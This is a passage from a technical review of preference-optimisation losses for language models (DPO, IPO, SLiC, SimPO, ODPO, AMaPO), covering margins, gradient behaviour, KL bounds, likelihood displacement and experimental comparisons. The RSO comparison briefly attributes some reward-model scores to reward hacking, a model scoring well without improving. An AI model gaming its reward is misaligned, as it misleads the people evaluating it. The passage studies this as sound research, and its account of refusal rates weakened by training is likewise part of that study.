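This is consistent with the guarantee of Wills and colleagues, which compares the loss with the minimum over all possible gaps. If the judges are unanimous, that minimum is zero, and 0.69 is far above it. The negative result is also a worst case, because the proof uses a dataset made up entirely of one such pair. For any finite set of pairs with unanimous, consistent verdicts, Mohri and Zhong prove that if the network can order all of them correctly and scale up its scores without limit, DPO's loss can approach zero, and the order is then correct.

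Their remedy is to subtract a margin γ from the scaled gap, which turns the logistic loss into log(1 + exp(γ − βρ)). This raises the loss for a tie, so a low loss is better evidence of the right order. But the new guarantee has an extra term for margins that the network can't reach. For the two near-synonyms that caused the problem, this term is almost 1, which allows an error rate of almost 100 per cent. The margin therefore doesn't help with them, although it does help with pairs that the network can separate.

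Adding a margin to the logistic loss changes how strong a preference the model learns. Suppose 80 per cent of judges prefer text A to text B, and the margin is 1 whichever text wins. The score gap that minimises the expected loss rises from 1.39 without the margin to 2.15 with it. Since σ(2.15) is about 90 per cent, applying σ to the trained gap overstates the share of judges who prefer A unless the calculation allows for the margin.

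Mohri and Zhong's method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to the distance between the two texts. The distance can be the difference in meaning, calculated from the texts' vectors, or the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. This avoids large margins for near-synonyms. However, the distance between two texts does not measure how much better one is. Adding "not" to an answer can make it wrong with a single edit, while two very different answers may be equally good. A third option, the difference between the rewards another model gives the two texts, is closer to measuring the strength of the preference.

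The experiments compared SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO, a method introduced by Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen in 2024. SimPO uses a logistic loss with a constant margin, but its score is the average log-probability per token, without a reference policy. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model, and measured the share of test pairs in the right order:

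| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct texts | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar texts | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

In a separate experiment with a Qwen model, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's answers to DPO's 58.5 per cent of the time. These results favour a variable margin, but a test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms casts doubt on Mohri and Zhong's explanation. They attribute SA-DPO's lower loss to a more relaxed margin on similar texts, yet SA-DPO finished with a gap of about 6.32 between the paired texts, compared with about 1.70 for DPO. SA-DPO's margin is never negative and DPO has none, so SA-DPO is more relaxed only than a loss with a large constant margin.

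### Taking strength from scores

The strength of a preference can mean how many judges share it or how much better they think one text is. If two answers differ by a single typing error, perhaps 99 per cent of judges will prefer the correct one, but hardly any will care much. Bradley–Terry gives this pair a large difference in reward because nearly all the judges agree. Labels must record more than the winner to capture how much better one text is.

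BRIO took this information from the distance between two summaries in a ranking. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought a similar idea to DPO in a method called ODPO. The scores can come from an automatic classifier or from human ratings. Judges can also grade the difference directly, as they did for Meta's Llama 2, where the options ranged from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". ODPO's loss is

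log(1 + exp(Δ − βρ)), where Δ = α · g(score of winner − score of loser)

The offset Δ acts as a margin, g is an increasing function, and α sets how much the scores affect the offset. With α = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. Amini and colleagues interpret the formula using the random errors behind the Bradley–Terry model. The formula uses the probability that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's by more than Δ, rather than the probability that it exceeds it at all.

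When the scaled gap reaches the offset Δ, the logistic loss still has half its maximum slope, so training continues to widen the gap, whereas a hinge loss stops widening it at the margin. If the verdicts are unanimous, the logistic loss still pushes the gap towards infinity, as in DPO.

The effect of the offset is easiest to see when g leaves the difference unchanged. The best scaled gap for a pair is then Δ + log(η/(1 − η)), with both terms measured in the same text's favour. The model adds the strength from the scores to the strength from the judges' agreement. Agarwal and colleagues note that this version fits their general form of DPO with a different base policy. The algebra gives a new reference proportional to

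P_ref(text) · exp(α · score(text)/β)

This is the best RLHF policy for a reward of α · score. ODPO with a plain difference in scores is therefore DPO with a reference policy that already gives extra probability to high-scoring texts.

Amini and colleagues first tested ODPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They built the preference pairs using scores from a sentiment classifier. They trained many models with different settings, plotted average reward against KL divergence from the starting model, and picked out the models that no other model beat on both measures. ODPO's share of these models was 100 per cent with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66 per cent with 7,500. In a similar test on avoiding toxic text, its share was 100 per cent with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57 per cent with 10,000.

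They also trained models to summarise, using human ratings of the summaries to set the offsets. ODPO's summaries beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, averaged over several sampling temperatures. Across tasks, ODPO's advantage was largest when preference pairs were scarce, which makes sense because each pair carries more information. Both methods use the same logistic curve, so these comparisons show the value of the extra scores rather than a defect in the curve.

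### AMaPO takes its margin from the model

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, also vary the margin from pair to pair, but they base it on how well the model currently ranks the pair, not on how strongly anyone prefers one text to the other. They argue that DPO gives too much of its gradient to pairs that are already in the right order and too little to those in the wrong order.

AMaPO starts from SimPO's score, the average log-probability per token multiplied by β. In each batch, it calculates the mean gap μ and the standard deviation s. When μ is positive, a pair whose gap r is at or above the mean gets no margin. A pair below the mean gets

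margin = β · exp(μ(μ − r)/s)

For example, with β = 3, μ = 0.5 and s = 1, a misranked pair with a gap of −1 gets a margin of about 6.4, a pair with a gap of 0.4 gets about 3.2, and a pair with a gap of 0.6 gets none. The pair at 0.4 gets a margin even though it is already in the right order, so the method doesn't separate correctly ranked pairs from misranked ones as cleanly as its description suggests. If the mean gap in a batch is negative, the published formula instead gives the margin to pairs above the mean.

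A model can rank a pair badly because the pair is difficult, because judges are almost evenly split or because the label is wrong. AMaPO gives a large margin in all three cases. It therefore focuses training on the model's errors instead of capturing how strong preferences are, and may give a mistaken label more weight than a correct one.

Deng and colleagues tested four models on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rates were:

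| | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 40.3% | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 44.7% | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| AMaPO | 26.4% | 46.1% | 24.3% | 34.5% |

SimPO is a fairer baseline for AMaPO than DPO is, because AMaPO and SimPO use the same score and differ only in the margin. AMaPO also differs from DPO in using a length-corrected score and no reference policy. It improves on SimPO by 1.4 to 4.4 points.

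RM-Bench, which tests whether models can recognise the better of two answers, shows a similar division. In its hard pairs, the worse answer has the better style. The base Llama model ranked 15.0 per cent of these pairs correctly after DPO, 23.3 per cent after SimPO and 25.4 per cent after AMaPO. Most of the improvement over DPO came with SimPO, and all three models still did far worse than chance. On easy pairs, where the better answer also has the better style, DPO scored 91.6 per cent and AMaPO 87.8 per cent.

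Removing parts of AMaPO lowered the win rate of one model and raised that of another. For the base Llama model, the win rate fell from 26.3 to 22.3 per cent when pairs above the mean no longer had a margin of zero, and to 20.7 per cent without the normalisation and exponential scaling. For the instruct model, the same changes raised it from 46.1 per cent to 48.6 and 47.2 per cent respectively. The instruct model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell slightly, from 7.2 to 6.7 and 7.0. A variable margin can improve on a constant one, but these results don't establish that AMaPO's particular formula is the reason.

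## How do the losses behave during training?

The gaps in the previous section are the ones that minimise each loss, but training starts some way from them and often stops before it arrives. What happens on the way depends on the slope of the loss. For one preference pair, a step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

−β f′(βρ) × [∇ log P(winner) − ∇ log P(loser)]

Here f′ is the slope of the loss curve, and ∇ log P(text) is the change in weights that raises the text's log-probability fastest. The reference policy is frozen, so it affects only ρ. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the first factor for the logistic loss as βσ(−βρ). The hinge, logistic and squared losses share the same bracket and differ only in this first factor, which determines how much each pair counts and, for the squared loss, reverses the pair's update when ρ exceeds its target.

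### Near the reference policy

Before the first step, the model is a copy of the reference policy, so ρ is zero and the weight is the same for every pair. The first step on a given batch therefore has the same direction under all three losses and differs only in length.

Tang and colleagues describe the next stage with a second-order expansion, which replaces the curve near zero with a parabola:

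average of f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)β · (average of ρ) + ½ f″(0)β² · (average of ρ²)

Here f″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Since f′(0) is negative, the middle term falls as winners become more likely relative to losers. The last term grows as the gap ρ moves away from zero in either direction, so it keeps the model close to the reference policy. Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of ρ but not of ρ², so the labels affect only the middle term.

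Completing the square turns this parabola into a squared loss, apart from a constant and an overall factor:

(β′ρ − 1)², where β′ = β · f″(0) / |f′(0)|

The logistic loss has slope −σ(−z) and curvature σ(z)σ(−z) at a scaled gap z. At zero these are −1/2 and 1/4, which gives a ratio of 1/2. The same calculation for all six of Tang and colleagues' losses gives:

| Loss | Slope at 0 | Curvature at 0 | Ratio |
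|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Savage | −0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Squared | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, DPO at 2β therefore resembles IPO at β, just as it did for weak preferences. For example, DPO at β = 0.2 expands to 0.693 − 0.1ρ + 0.005ρ², which is half of (0.1ρ − 1)² plus a constant. IPO's gradient is twice as large, but a different learning rate can offset this. In Azar and colleagues' notation, the matching τ for IPO is a quarter of DPO's β, so an experiment that sets both β and τ to 0.1 gives IPO a pull towards the reference policy four times as strong as DPO's.

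The parabola approximates the logistic loss well as long as the scaled gap βρ is small. At a scaled gap of 1, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.27 and the parabola has a slope of −0.25. At 2 the slopes are −0.12 and 0, and at 3 they are −0.05 and +0.25, so minimizing the parabola shrinks the gap while minimizing the logistic loss still widens it. With β = 0.1, the approximation is good until ρ is about 10.

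Below the margin, the hinge loss is exactly the line 1 − βρ. It has no ρ² term and therefore no curvature at zero, so the method can't match it to any squared loss. Its gradient pushes the gap wider with constant strength until the gap reaches the margin, then drops abruptly to zero.

Tang and colleagues tested how well the theory predicts the effect of β by training T5 models to summarise. At large β, the KL divergence stayed lowest with the squared and truncated quadratic losses, was higher with the hinge, and grew most with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. The expansion alone doesn't predict this order, since it groups the exponential loss with the squared loss and gives the hinge no restraint, so the shape of the curve at larger gaps must matter too. The best β was about 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and about 10 for most of the others, a bigger difference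 than the predicted factor of two. In a second evaluation with a different judge, all six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1. The predicted ratio is a reasonable first guess for converting β between losses, but a search is still needed.

### Once the gaps are large

The three curves have quite different slopes away from zero. The table shows the slope with respect to the scaled gap. A negative slope means training widens the gap.

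| Scaled gap βρ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | −0.88 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.007 |
| Hinge loss | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared loss | −6 | −2 | +2 | +8 |

Suppose the data contain one verdict on a pair, and the pair's scaled gap starts at 0 and can move freely at a speed equal to the size of the loss's slope. Under the hinge loss, the gap reaches 1 in one unit of time and stops. Under the squared loss, it approaches 1 ever more slowly and is within 0.01 of it after 2.3 units. Under the logistic loss, the gap keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of time. It takes 2.7 units to reach 1, about 8 to reach 2, 152 to reach 5 and 22,000 to reach 10.

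This slowdown gives some protection, and Tang and colleagues consider it a form of regularisation. The protection is weaker in practice than in the example, because language models are usually trained with optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradient. If the gradients of all pairs shrink together, the steps shrink much less than the gradients do.

Pairs also share weights, so a pair's gap can keep changing after the gradient of its own loss reaches zero. Under the hinge loss, the gap of a pair beyond the margin changes with training on the other pairs. The squared loss pushes the same gap back toward the margin. Its slope at a scaled gap of 5 is +8, which is larger in size than its slope for a wrongly ordered pair with a scaled gap of −2. Much of the gradient in training with the squared loss can therefore go toward narrowing gaps that are already in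 the right direction.

The left side of the table matters for mislabelled pairs. If the model has correctly learned that the labelled loser is better, the pair may have a scaled gap of −5. Its pull on the weights is then six times its starting value under the squared loss, twice its starting value under the logistic loss, and unchanged under the hinge loss.

### Curvature and the distance from the best policy

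A low loss is useful only if it implies a good policy, and Agarwal and colleagues derive a bound that connects the two. They compare the trained model with a benchmark policy, the one that minimises the expected loss on every pair. If the trained model's expected loss exceeds the benchmark's by ε, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let c be the least curvature of the loss over the range of gaps that occur. The average squared error in the gaps is then at most a multiple of ε/c.
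2. This error is an average over texts in the dataset. A coverage constant C limits how much larger it can be on texts that the benchmark would write.
3. The error on those texts limits the KL divergence between the benchmark and the trained model. When ε is small, the bound is proportional to √(Cε/c).

Halving the curvature therefore has the same effect on the main term as doubling the excess loss. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The curvature of the logistic loss falls from 0.25 at a scaled gap of 0 to 0.105 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, and it keeps falling exponentially.

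Where a loss has low curvature, the scaled gap can vary widely while the loss barely changes. Suppose many judges have compared a pair, and the average loss on it is within 0.01 of its minimum. Under the squared loss, the scaled gap must be within 0.1 of its ideal value, whatever that value is. Under the logistic loss, it must be within about 0.28 if the ideal gap is 0, but if the ideal gap is 5, it can be anywhere from 3.6 to 7.4. That range hardly matters for predicting the judges, because it corresponds to 97.5 to 99.9 per cent agreement, but it matters for the policy. At β = 0.1 the range in ρ is 36 to 74, so two models with nearly the same loss could differ by a factor of 10¹⁶ in how much more probable they make the winner.

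Agarwal and colleagues measured the gaps at the end of training on a summarisation task. The average ρ was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, and the corresponding curvatures with respect to the scaled gap were 0.00066 and 2. Multiplying these by β² gives the curvatures with respect to ρ, which for DPO at β = 0.1 is less than 0.00001. DPO has no term that stops ρ from growing, and the bound weakens as ρ grows.

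The bound's most important assumption is realizability, which requires a single policy to give every pair its ideal gap. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, such a policy can exist for the logistic loss but not for the squared loss, as the earlier example with 80 per cent majorities showed. Agarwal and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that requires only approximate realizability.

Coverage is a separate assumption about the data. It holds, for example, if no text is more than C times as likely under the benchmark as under the process that produced the dataset. It can also hold in a looser sense if what the model learns from texts in the dataset carries over to other texts. The ordinary hinge loss fails the simplest version of the curvature condition because its graph consists of two straight lines. The truncated quadratic loss has curvature only below the margin.

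### The penalty applies to the dataset, not to the model's own texts

The ρ² term in the expansion resembles the KL penalty in RLHF. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the average gradient of ½ρ², provided that both texts in each pair are fresh samples from the model being trained. DPO and IPO use texts from a fixed dataset instead, so the ρ² term is not an exact substitute for the KL penalty.

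To show that this can matter, Tang and colleagues built an example that uses numbers instead of texts. The reference policy is a mixture of three bell curves, the dataset comes from three narrower ones centered elsewhere, and the trained policy is the reference shifted by an adjustable amount. Both the KL divergence and the dataset penalty are zero when the shift is zero, but the penalty also has local minima at other shifts, some far from zero. Gradient descent on the penalty could settle at one of these minima and leave the KL divergence high.

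Real training begins at a shift of zero, where the two measures agree. The example therefore shows that the penalty may not bring back a model that has already moved away, but it does not show that the penalty fails from the start. In the summarisation experiments, the two measures rose together when β was large. When β was small, the dataset penalty grew quickly and the two measures were less closely related.

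Tang and colleagues also say that the KL divergence varied far more than the penalty, even where the two were well correlated. Their figures support this only in absolute terms. The KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2, so both grew roughly a hundredfold. This is still a practical problem, because training controls the penalty, and a small absolute change in the penalty went with a change about ten times as large in the KL divergence, which is the quantity that matters.

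### Texts that the data do not cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that the difference can be unlimited. Their example has only three possible texts, and the reference policy gives the third zero probability, so it never appears in the data. A trained policy can give the third text some probability without changing the loss on the first two, which makes its KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

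Earlier examples of this kind relied on unanimous judges or on large errors in the learned rewards. Song and colleagues show that the failure is possible even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry with bounded rewards and DPO learns those rewards accurately on the texts it has seen. They prove a similar result for IPO, even when it reaches the lowest possible loss on the texts in the data, and they conjecture that other offline methods share the problem. A hinge on ρ does share it, because any function of ρ stays the same when both scores fall by the same amount.

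DPO has a guarantee under global coverage, which means that no policy can make any text more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Its shortfall from the best achievable result is then at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the error in the learned rewards on the reference policy's texts. Because RLHF computes the KL penalty on the model's own samples, it needs only local coverage, where the same limit applies just to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, moving away from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most 2R′. The best policy's penalty is never larger than its gain in reward, so its KL divergence is at most 2R′/β.

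A language model never gives a text exactly zero probability, so the infinite divergence is an idealisation. Suppose the reference model gives a text a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, which is not unusual for a few hundred tokens, and training raises the model's probability of producing it to 1 per cent. This adds only about 1.9 to the KL divergence, and the change is hard to foresee from the dataset or detect from the size of the divergence. RLHF has the same weakness to a lesser degree, and Song and colleagues note that even a modest KL divergence allows an enormous ratio between the two models' probabilities for a single text.

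HyPO keeps DPO's logistic loss and adds a KL penalty on unlabeled texts that the model generates during training. After one pass through a dataset of Reddit summaries, the KL divergence of a model with 1.4 billion parameters was 27 with HyPO and 45 with DPO. For a model twice the size, it was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. Both methods used the same logistic loss, so the lower divergence came from the penalty on generated texts.

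### Both texts can lose probability

The loss depends on the difference between the two texts' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both texts become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the winners' average log-probability during successful training. Some other text must then become more likely. They call the displacement benign if that text is about as good as the winner, and catastrophic if it is much worse.

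Consider a model with only two weights. Suppose that ∇ log P(winner) is (1, 0) and ∇ log P(loser) is (2, 1). Training moves the weights along the difference, (−1, −1). For a small step of size s, the winner's log-probability changes by −s and the loser's by −3s. The gap grows by 2s, and yet the winner has become less likely. In general the winner falls whenever

∇ log P(winner) · ∇ log P(loser) > |∇ log P(winner)|²

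The weight change that lowers the losing sequence's score also lowers the winning sequence's score, by more than the part of the update meant to raise the winner's score increases it.

This condition doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers DPO, IPO, SLiC and the wider GPO family, and the loss enters their formulas for a single pair only as a multiplying factor, −ℓ′, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the gap. If training uses one pair and very small steps, the weights follow the same path under every loss, though the logistic loss takes them further along it. With many pairs the paths differ, because each loss weights the pairs differently, but changing the loss still mainly changes the size of the displacement. Agarwal and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since the squared loss also lowered the log-probabilities of both winners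 and losers, but by less.

Razin and colleagues first tested a minimal case, a single prompt with one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". IPO gave similar results.

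A model represents the prompt as a hidden vector, and each token has its own vector, called an unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of the two. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction largely cancels out their shared negative meaning, so the move may raise the score of "Yes" more than that of "No".

Suppose the first coordinate of each token's vector measures negation and the second plainness, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). The hidden vector then moves along (−1, 1), and each step of that size changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, as intended, but "Yes" also gains 2 on "No".

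Ren and Sutherland had earlier attributed the winner's falling probability to a squeezing effect, in which pushing down the loser moves probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. Razin and colleagues reply that this can't be the full cause. They prove that if the hidden vector stays fixed and only the token vectors change, as in the simple model behind that explanation, training on a single pair of one-token responses never lowers the winner's probability.

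For longer texts, they derive a measure of risk called the CHES score. It adds up the hidden vectors along each text to give two totals, H(winner) and H(loser), and then computes

H(winner) · H(loser) − |H(winner)|²

This has the same form as the condition on gradients. Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The winners' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits between the two texts, which others had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the effect.

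Displacement can weaken the behaviour that training is meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals, so winner and loser were similar. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, even though the data favoured only refusal. Training on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

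A fall in both probabilities can also be a good sign. Song and colleagues point out that the best answer may be missing from the data, and the model should then move probability away from both texts in a pair. In a version of their example, three texts have features A = (1, 0), B = (0.5, 0.5) and C = (0, 1), and all are equally likely at first. The data contain only B and C, and judges prefer B. Training moves the scores along B − C. When A's score has risen by 1 and C's has fallen by 1, the probabilities are 67 per cent for A, 24 for B and 9 for C. B has lost probability to A, which no judge has seen. If the reward is linear in these features, A is the best text and the model has generalised correctly. "Yes" gained on "No" in the same way, but the direction in that case had little to do with quality.

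### What an extra vote guarantees

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, ask what happens to a trained model when the data gain one more comparison that favours text A over text B. Their main theorem concerns the gap. If the comparison has a small weight w, the gap between A and B changes by about

w · |ℓ′| · gᵀH⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the gap and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, gᵀH⁻¹g is positive for any nonzero g, so the gap grows. Bareilles and colleagues call this local pairwise monotonicity.

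The proof requires a smooth curve that slopes downwards everywhere. The logistic loss meets this condition, but SLiC's hinge has a corner and IPO's parabola turns upwards. Because IPO's curve turns upwards, another vote for the winner pulls the gap back towards the target of 10 if other pairs have already pushed it to 12.

Even for DPO, the theorem assumes an ideal case, in which the loss has a minimum with curvature in every direction. The logistic loss has no finite minimum when all the verdicts can be satisfied, and large networks usually have directions in which the loss is flat. A simpler result, which needs no minimum, is that one small gradient step on a single pair increases the gap unless the gap's gradient is zero.

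Neither result extends to the scores of the individual texts. Bareilles and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the winner's score to rise, but the condition involves a matrix with a row for every possible text, and they consider the condition very unlikely to hold for a language model. When they took single DPO steps with six Llama models on UltraFeedback, the winner's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and so did the loser's.

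### Why an anchor term helps

An anchor term pushes on one text by itself, which a loss on differences does not do. Razin and colleagues show that a cross-entropy term on the winner with weight λ adds λ|∇ log P(winner)|² to the rate at which the winner's log-probability changes. This amount is never negative, whatever the loser's gradient.

Whether the anchor is strong enough depends partly on the shape of the loss. In the model with two weights, the winner falls while the pair's weight in the gradient exceeds λ. With β = 0.1, that weight starts at 0.05 under the logistic loss. If λ = 0.02 and the two gradients stay the same, the winner falls until the scaled gap is about 1.4 and then recovers. Under the hinge loss, the weight is 0.1 up to the margin, so the winner falls faster and recovers only when ρ reaches 10.

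*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a DPO run with such an anchor. The loser's reward (its log-ratio multiplied by β) fell to −14.2, while the winner's stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. We would expect this if the anchor works, but there was no run without the anchor to show that the winner's reward would otherwise have fallen.

The anchor has limits too. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but removing the pairs with similar texts raised the refusal rate more. An anchor on the winner supports only that text's probability and doesn't determine which other texts gain the probability taken from the loser.

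Another remedy changes the log-ratio instead of adding a term. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance from the reference policy. Each measure is defined by a function of the ratio between a text's trained and reference probabilities. The theory predicts more displacement the further the ratio that minimizes this function is below 1. That ratio is 0.37 for DPO, 0.57 for an earlier variant called χPO, and 1 for the proposed method, SquaredPO. The square in the name refers to the measure of distance, not to IPO's squared loss, and the method can keep the logistic loss.

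## What happened when the losses were compared directly?

When researchers use the same model and data and tune each loss, the hinge, logistic and squared losses usually produce models of similar quality. Large differences appear in long training runs, where the logistic loss can severely degrade a model that the squared loss does not harm. Some experiments also varied the reference policy or the preference pairs, and those choices often affected the results more than the choice of loss.

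### Three losses and three sources of data

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* tested every combination of three losses and three sources of preference pairs. Each combination started from T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, after ordinary fine-tuning. One task was to summarise Reddit posts from TL;DR, which has 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. The other used Anthropic HH, a set of conversations in which people chose the more helpful of two replies.

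The losses were the logistic loss on ρ (which is DPO), the hinge on ρ, and the hinge on the plain gap in log-probability. The last of these is SLiC-HF's loss without its anchor. The pairs came from three sources:

- **Human pairs.** People had compared texts written by other models.
- **Model samples.** The fine-tuned model wrote new texts, and a reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the human pairs, chose the winners.
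- **Filtered samples.** The reward model also helped to select which of the new texts to compare.

The filter is called RSO. The fine-tuned model generates 64 texts for a prompt, and RSO accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/0.5), where r is the text's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the texts still available. A text whose reward is 0.5 below the highest has a 37 per cent chance of being accepted, and one that is 1 below has a 14 per cent chance. RSO repeats this until it has eight texts. These approximate a sample from the best policy under a KL penalty with weight 0.5, so the training pairs resemble what the finished model should generate.

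Each cell in the table gives two win rates against the target text from fine-tuning. The first is from a prompted PaLM 2 model, and the second is from a separate reward model.

| Task and pairs | Logistic on ρ | Hinge on ρ | Hinge on plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, human pairs | 67.7 / 76.1 | 66.6 / 76.4 | 60.5 / 79.8 |
| TL;DR, model samples | 69.0 / 78.1 | 68.5 / 76.6 | 67.3 / 80.2 |
| TL;DR, filtered samples | 71.9 / 82.2 | 70.8 / 83.5 | 69.3 / 84.4 |
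| HH, human pairs | 24.0 / 36.1 | 22.9 / 37.2 | 15.7 / 27.6 |
| HH, model samples | 39.6 / 58.7 | 36.0 / 56.6 | 30.7 / 54.6 |
| HH, filtered samples | 41.0 / 59.2 | 38.6 / 57.8 | 32.6 / 55.2 |

The first two columns differ only in the loss curve. When PaLM 2 was the judge, the logistic loss scored higher than the hinge loss in all six rows, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. When the reward model was the judge, each loss scored higher in three rows, by at most 2.1 points. Any advantage of the logistic loss here is small and depends on the judge.

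Adding the reference policy to the hinge raised PaLM 2's scores in every row, by 1.1 to 7.2 points. The reward model's scores also rose on HH but, as in the earlier example, were higher for the plain hinge on TL;DR. The RSO team attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a reward model without improving. The plain hinge also got the highest TL;DR scores from the reward model that had labelled the sampled pairs. Both reward models were trained on the same human comparisons, so they may share mistakes. But the team did not ask people to compare the two hinges, so PaLM 2 may have been wrong instead.

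Changing the data had the biggest effect. On HH, replacing the human pairs with model samples raised DPO's win rate from 24.0 to 39.6 per cent. On the human pairs, replacing the hinge on ρ with the logistic loss added only 1.1 points. The new data differed in several ways at once: the model generated the texts itself, the prompts came from the fine-tuning set, and a much larger model supplied the labels. On TL;DR, switching to model samples added only 1.3 points, and filtering them added another 2.8.

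Training on comparisons between texts also mattered more than which loss was used. A baseline called RAFT fine-tuned the model on only the best of its own samples. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it scored 53.8 per cent on TL;DR and 25.0 on HH. On model samples, all three losses scored at least 67.3 on TL;DR and 30.7 on HH.

### How far to trust one-point differences

The RSO experiments used β = 0.05 for every loss, which gives both hinges a margin of 20. The team chose 0.05 because it did best on TL;DR among 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, but they did not tune β separately for each loss and task. The same β restrains the model more under some losses than others, so a shared value can happen to favour one of them. The results also vary a little between evaluations. The paper reports DPO on TL;DR model samples twice, with the same score from the labelling reward model but win rates of 69.0 and 68.5 per cent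 as judged by PaLM 2. This gap of 0.5 points is about half the difference between the two curves on human pairs.

Human raters saw three outputs side by side, all from models trained with the same loss but on different data, so their votes reflect differences in the data and do not show which loss is better. On TL;DR, they chose the model trained on filtered samples 48 per cent of the time with the logistic loss and 46 per cent with the hinge on ρ. They chose the model trained on human pairs 21 per cent of the time with either loss.

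The raters also scored each output from 1 to 5. With filtered samples, the average on TL;DR was 4.02 for the logistic loss and 3.97 for the hinge. On HH, the hinge averaged 3.60 and the logistic loss 3.37, although the logistic loss had ranked first on both automatic measures. Raters judged the two losses in separate tasks, so they may not have used the scale in the same way.

The losses also ranked differently on a new task. The RSO team took a model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries and used preferences from Reddit to improve its summaries of CNN/DailyMail news articles. The hinge on ρ beat the logistic loss by 42.2 per cent to 39.7 with filtered samples and by 40.6 to 38.6 with model samples. The logistic loss won by 37.4 to 33.9 with the original human pairs.

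For comparison, replacing T5-large with an 11-billion-parameter policy raised DPO's win rate on human pairs from 67.7 to 85.0 per cent on TL;DR and from 24.0 to 52.8 per cent on HH. With this larger policy, filtered samples added only another 1.0 point on TL;DR but 17.5 on HH, so better data can still matter a great deal for a larger model. Adding the anchor to the plain hinge made almost no difference on TL;DR model samples. The win rate was 67.3 per cent without it and stayed between 67.4 and 67.8 per cent with weights from 0.5 to 500.

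### Six losses over a wide range of β

Tang and colleagues avoided the problem of a shared β by training with many values of β. They compared all six losses from their family on the TL;DR task, using the log-ratio gap each time.

The main experiment used artificial preferences. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair in the dataset and later judged the results, so the labels and the evaluation followed the same standard. A much smaller T5 model was trained on these pairs for 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, the preference model compared the T5 model's summaries with those of a strong fixed model that had been trained with direct access to the preference model.

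Each checkpoint gives one point on a graph of win rate against KL divergence from the starting model. The six sets of points largely overlapped, so no loss gave a clearly higher win rate than the others at the same KL divergence. For every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the peaks were at about the same win rate and KL divergence.

Quality fell after the peak even though the same judge had labelled the training data. In RLHF, quality often falls because the policy exploits mistakes in a reward model. Here the labels matched the judge's preferences, so a likelier cause is that training pushed the model towards texts that the training pairs barely covered.

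Performance peaked near β = 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and near 10 for most of the others. The evidence for the logistic loss is less consistent, since Tang and colleagues also report that it performed best over the whole of training with β of about 1. With β = 0.01, the logistic loss easily moved the model too far from its starting point and quality fell, while β = 100 kept the model so close that it could hardly improve. The other losses followed a similar pattern.

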